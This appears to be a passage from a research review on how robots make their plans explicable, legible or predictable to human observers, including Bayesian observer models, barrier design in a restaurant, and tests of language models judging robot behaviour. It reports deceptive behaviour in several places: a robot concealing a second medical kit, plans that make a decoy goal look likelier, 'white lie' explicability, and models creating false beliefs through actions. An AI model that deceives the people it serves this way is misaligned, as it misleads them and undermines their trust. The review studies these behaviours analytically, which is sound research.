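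They tested this in two online studies, in which participants saw illustrations of the robot's behaviour with and without one informative action. In the first study, 25 of 31 people recognised that the robot was helping when it showed the contents of the wagon, compared with six when it did not. In the second, 24 of 27 did so when the robot announced that four rooms were empty, compared with six without the announcement. The results are strong evidence that a single revealing action can help people recognise that a robot is helping, although no participant worked with a real robot.

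The robot in the second study also took away one of two medical kits without revealing that there were two, although the person's task was to find them all. Kulkarni and colleagues describe this as hiding unnecessary complexity. In a real rescue, the person might need the other kit.

In *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings*, Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan (2023) reverse the roles by having the hidden observer act against the agent it watches. In their example, a thief enters a showroom, believing that its automatic doors open at random. A hidden defender chooses which doors open to steer the thief towards a trap. The defender can act for only a limited number of steps, because a thief who keeps seeing the same door open may become suspicious. The limit comes from the shortest series of events that would fit the hypothesis "anything can happen here" better than it fits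 the thief's beliefs about the doors.

In simulations, the defender reduced the attacker's expected reward in every setting that the planner solved, except two where the attacker could not reach the goal anyway. The defender's interference was easy to hide in these tests because the probability of a random slip was 0.5.

### Scoring how likely each goal looks

Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, estimate how probable each goal looks instead of counting the possible ones. Their estimate depends on how efficient the observed actions would be for each goal:

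cost of the best plan for the goal ÷ cost of the best plan for the goal that includes the observed actions.

A score of 1 means the actions are an efficient way to reach the goal, and a lower score makes the goal less probable. In the 12-action blocks plan, A on B takes at least six actions, so it scores 6/12, or 0.5. D on C takes at least eight, so it scores 8/12, or about 0.67. B on C takes none and scores 0. An observer reasoning this way would consider D on C the most likely goal. The plan would therefore hide the true goal and also make a decoy look more likely, which Sreedharan and colleagues call deception rather than obfuscation.

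Persiani and Hellström also measure legibility after every step, so a plan that reveals its goal early scores higher than one that reveals it at the end. Their method allows the observer's model to differ from the agent's. For example, a rescue robot may know about obstacles that do not appear on its commander's map. The robot can choose a route that makes its destination clear on that map, even if the route crosses some obstacles and is less efficient.

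The method uses an existing planner to generate up to 200 different plans for the true goal, then picks the one with the best legibility after subtracting a penalty for length. It can therefore miss a more legible plan outside those candidates, and it does not guarantee how many goals the observer will rule out.

In tests on nine domains with 200 candidates and no length penalty, the chosen plans were on average 1.54 times as legible as the optimal plans by this measure, but 2.09 times as long. In the blocks problems, they were about six times as long. With a moderate penalty, the chosen plans averaged 1.16 times as legible and 1.36 times as long as the optimal plans. Persiani and Hellström did not test whether people find these plans legible.

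## Choosing among the measures, and when to change the environment

A designer who wants people to understand a robot has to decide what they most need to understand. Explicable, legible and predictable plans serve different purposes, and a robot often cannot have all three at once. Chakraborti and colleagues, who presented their taxonomy at the planning conference ICAPS in 2019, sort the aims by what the observer knows and is trying to infer:

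| Aim | What the observer knows | What the observer is trying to infer | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicability | The goal | Whether the plan fits their expectations | During the plan or at the end |
| Predictability | The goal | Which steps come next | Only during the plan |
| Legibility | A list of possible goals | Which goal is the true one | Mostly during the plan |

One of their examples is a robot that crosses a grid and cannot go backwards. Its arm sticks out and might hit a wall, so the robot takes a longer route than the observer expects. After the first move only one route is left, so the observer can predict every remaining step, even though the plan makes no sense to them. Predictability and explicability conflict in this way only once the robot has started. Before that, the observer can predict only a plan they expect, so a plan that is predictable from the start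 is also explicable.

The best measure to aim for depends on the person's role. Chakraborti and colleagues cite a study in which legibility was more useful than predictability when people worked with a robot. A predictable robot can still give its partner little chance to plan around it. Chakraborti's group also suspects that explicability matters less as people get used to a robot's quirks, while partners always need to coordinate.

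The taxonomy also casts doubt on the first explicability score, which depends on whether people can connect each action with a task. Someone may understand an action's purpose without having expected the action, so the score arguably mixes two aims.

Earlier studies were hard to combine because they assumed different kinds of observers. Most work on cooperative robots assumed an observer who saw everything but had a wrong model of the robot, while most work on hiding goals assumed one who had the right model but saw only part of what happened. Chakraborti and colleagues knew of no study that covered uncertainty about the goal and the plan together.

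### A single account of the observer's beliefs

In 2021, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, derived all three measures from one description of how an observer reasons. The observer considers several models that the agent might have and gives each a probability. After each action, the observer updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

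P(model | actions so far) ∝ P(actions so far | model) × P(model).

A common choice is to make the probability of a behaviour under a model proportional to e^(−β × cost), so lower-cost behaviour is more likely. β sets how strongly the observer expects efficiency. When β is zero, all behaviours are equally likely.

The observer also considers a model, M₀, which stands for "none of the models I have thought of". M₀ gives every behaviour the same small probability, as if the agent acted at random, and the observer at first thinks M₀ is unlikely. If the agent does something that makes little sense under the other models, M₀ becomes more probable. The observer can therefore come to suspect an explanation that the agent never considered when it planned.

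The measures are then:

- Explicability is 1 − P(M₀ | actions so far), the observer's confidence that at least one of their own explanations is right.
- Legibility is the total probability of the observer's explicit models that have the true goal. The agent can use the same score to convey something else about itself, such as what it is able to do.
- Predictability is the probability that the observer gives to the steps the agent will actually take next, averaged over the models.

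The planner subtracts the chosen score from one at each step and minimises the weighted sum of the results. If the early steps have large weights, the robot reveals its goal early, which the definition of a j-legible plan does not require.

Each earlier definition follows from a restriction on the observer. For explicability, the observer has one explicit model besides M₀ and judges the whole plan. All plans are equally likely under M₀, so the score depends only on the plan's likelihood under the explicit model. This likelihood falls as the plan's cost rises above the minimum, so the score works like the earlier cost-based distance.

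M₀ has zero probability for both legibility and predictability. For legibility, the explicit models differ only in their goals and one of them is correct, so the score is the probability of the true goal. For predictability, the only explicit model is the agent's own.

### When two measures favour different plans

Sreedharan and colleagues compare the measures with an office robot that can move down, left or right but never return to a square. It is fetching coffee, and its manager thinks it may be delivering either coffee or mail. They consider four ways for the robot to begin:

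| Beginning | What the manager sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | An efficient start for either errand | Explicable but not legible |
| P2 | An efficient start for coffee | Explicable and legible |
| P3 | An equally inefficient start for both errands, leading to a corridor the robot would follow in either case | Predictable but not legible |
| P4 | A long detour that rules out mail | Legible only if M₀ has zero probability |

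P2 is the best choice if the manager needs to know whether coffee is on its way. If the manager only needs to keep out of the robot's path, P3 is better.

P4 shows why M₀ matters. Suppose the manager starts with a probability of 0.45 for coffee, 0.45 for mail and 0.1 for M₀. The detour has a probability of 0.001 if the robot is fetching coffee, zero if it is delivering mail and 0.01 under M₀. Without M₀, the manager would be certain that the goal was coffee. With it, the probability of coffee is

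(0.45 × 0.001) ÷ (0.45 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.31.

The manager would think another explanation, such as a fault, was more likely. In this account, legibility counts only some of the models that explicability counts, so it cannot exceed explicability, and a plan that baffles the observer cannot reveal a goal well.

Explicability can also conflict with honesty. If none of the observer's models is correct, a robot that acts as expected reinforces a false belief. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that such behaviour is a white lie, since it is meant only to ease the interaction. A robot could instead choose the least surprising of the plans that are optimal in its own model, but they consider this a lie by omission.

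The account assumes that the observer does not expect the robot to consider the observer's beliefs. Someone who knows the robot is trying to communicate may read a detour as a signal rather than a fault. The researchers had run only preliminary user studies of the account's new predictions, and their formulas cover single encounters.

### Barriers in a restaurant

When a robot repeats its tasks, a designer can also change the surroundings. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that carries food from a restaurant kitchen to two booths. It has to go around the tables because it cannot pass between them, but customers do not know this and expect it to take the direct route. No change of plan would help, but two barriers would show customers that the direct route is closed, so they would expect the longer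 one.

The method searches through combinations of possible changes for the one that minimises

α × inexplicability + β × design cost + κ × plan cost.

Here α, β and κ are weights that the designer chooses, and this β is unrelated to the one in the Bayesian account. The plan cost is necessary because a robot locked in a cage would be perfectly explicable but could do no useful work.

The three terms grow differently with repetition. The restaurant pays for the barriers once, but the robot pays the cost of its plan on every run. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that surprise fades, so the inexplicability of each run counts γ times as much as that of the run before. Over T runs, the total is the inexplicability of one run multiplied by

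1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T) ÷ (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, ten runs count as about 6.5 first-time surprises, and no number of runs counts as more than 10.

In the restaurant test, the method chose no barriers for one run and the two barriers for ten. The method measures inexplicability as e^d, where d is the difference in cost between the robot's plan and the plan the customer expects. Suppose the detour is four steps longer than customers expect and each barrier adds 30 to the total. The barriers reduce inexplicability from e⁴, or about 54.6, to e⁰, which is 1. On one run, this reduction of 53.6 is less than the 60 that the two barriers add. Over ten runs, the reduction is about 349.

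### Results in simulation

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the method on 20 design problems in each of three domains from the International Planning Competition. In Blocksworld, the observer wrongly believed that the robot could pick up several blocks at once. In IPC-Grid, they believed it could move diagonally. In Driverlog, a delivery domain, they believed that packages could go on or off a truck wherever the driver was. The results for one repetition were:

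| Domain | Inexplicability without changes | With changes | Fall | Plan length without changes | With changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 14.11 | 2.18 | 84.5% | 8.69 | 9.52 |
| IPC-Grid | 3,571.84 | 1,455.39 | 59.3% | 24.84 | 24.84 |
| Driverlog | 2.26 | 1.60 | 29.1% | 8.46 | 9.17 |

The percentages are hard to compare. Each extra step of difference multiplies the score by about 2.7, so a few problems can largely determine an average. In IPC-Grid, the standard deviation without changes was more than three times the mean. A plan that exactly meets expectations still scores 1, so the Driverlog average could have fallen by at most 56%, and the method achieved about half of that reduction.

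The paper also reports a 93.7% fall in total cost for IPC-Grid, but this appears to be a mistake, because the "before" figure is identical to the one for ten repetitions. Recalculating from the other columns gives a fall of about 59%.

Some of these changes are closer to explaining the robot than to rebuilding its environment. In IPC-Grid, the method removed diagonal moves that the robot could never make, which in practice may mean telling people about the limitation. This corrected the observer's model without adding steps to the robot's plan. In the other two domains, new rules forced the robot to take extra steps.

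Those extra steps matter over many runs. In Driverlog, the new rules require the driver to get out before loading or unloading. On average, the changes chosen for a single run reduced inexplicability by 0.66 and lengthened the plan by 0.71 steps. With the weights used in that test (α = 1, β = κ = 0.25), the same changes would have these effects:

| Runs | Saving in inexplicability | Extra plan cost |
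|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 6.6 | 8.9 |

The changes add a one-off cost of 0.2. By 50 runs they are no longer worthwhile, because the saving has nearly reached its maximum while the plan cost keeps growing. In a separate test on one Driverlog problem, the method also chose no changes at 50 runs for any of the four values of α tested. A designer who wants explicable behaviour over that many runs can raise α.

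These choices depend on an assumption about how people's surprise fades, which Kulkarni and colleagues did not test with human subjects. Surprise may fade more quickly than they assume, or a person may become more worried each time the robot does something strange. The calculation also assumes that the same person watches every run. In a restaurant with new customers each day, the robot would surprise people afresh, and the case for barriers would be stronger.

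### Language models as stand-ins for the observer

All these methods need a model of what people expect. A robot could instead describe its plan to a language model and ask how a person would see it. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo in this role. They wrote 20 situations in five settings, covering explicable, legible, predictable and obfuscatory behaviour. In one situation, a robot has to take a block to a place on its left or right. It picks up the block and steps left, and the question is whether this is legible.

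The team gave the same questions to 100 people, 20 per setting. GPT-4's answers were similar to theirs, and people generally agreed with its explanations. Its performance dropped when the team added irrelevant details, such as a label on the robot. When the team added that the observer could not see the robot, the right answer became "can't say", and GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 situations. In a follow-up with a blurred video of a real robot, 15 of 20 people chose "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that could process images reported that it could not see the robot acting, but still answered wrongly.

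Verma and colleagues concluded that the models' apparent grasp of other minds was an illusion. One of their tests supports this only weakly. They asked GPT-4 the same questions ten times and its answers varied, but the results they highlight come from the most random setting. The good scores on the original questions are also less impressive because the prompts defined each type of behaviour, and at least one stated which route the observer expected, so the model did not have to work that out.

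Newer models are more reliable on tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others think. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude, made few mistakes on standard stories. The models also solved most of the simple tasks altered to mislead them. Nearly all of them failed two altered tasks, and GPT-5 earned half marks on one of these. The researchers think the right answers to these two are obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. Failing such tasks is a serious weakness in a model that stands in for a person watching a robot.

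Inferring a goal from actions is closer to judging legibility. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from block-stacking problems in which a model correctly identified the most likely goal. In other cases, it rated every goal equally likely, or narrowed 21 goals to eight and left out the true one. A robot that relied on such a model to judge legibility could reject a legible plan or choose one that misleads people.

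*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can shape beliefs through actions, as legible and obfuscatory plans do. The models moved objects and directed characters between rooms so that the characters would form particular true or false beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, though its results varied more than the participants' did between settings such as a hospital and a hotel. Both people and models were less successful at creating false beliefs than true ones. The characters updated their beliefs by fixed rules, so success does not show that a real observer would draw the intended conclusion.

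Models may have particular trouble recognising when a robot seems strange. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had five models rate conversations between a robot and 25 older adults. The models' ratings of enjoyment matched people's own fairly well, with correlations of up to 0.72. Their ratings of how strange the conversation felt correlated negatively with people's for every model, from −0.44 to −0.67, though a reversal this consistent could also come from a scoring error. The study covered conversations rather than physical plans, but explicability is meant to prevent something close to this sense of strangeness.

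People also disagree with one another. In *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people what a companion robot should do in 210 home situations. GPT-5.6-sol, answering by a vote among 16 personalities it played, matched a person's first choice 41% of the time. Always giving the most popular human answer for each situation would have matched only 49% of the time, so much of the mismatch comes from differences between people. In about 12% of cases, the model chose something the person had marked as inappropriate.

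These participants chose what they wanted the robot to do, which is not always what they would expect it to do. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a person may not want a robot to vacuum while they sleep, whether or not they expect its designers to have prevented it.
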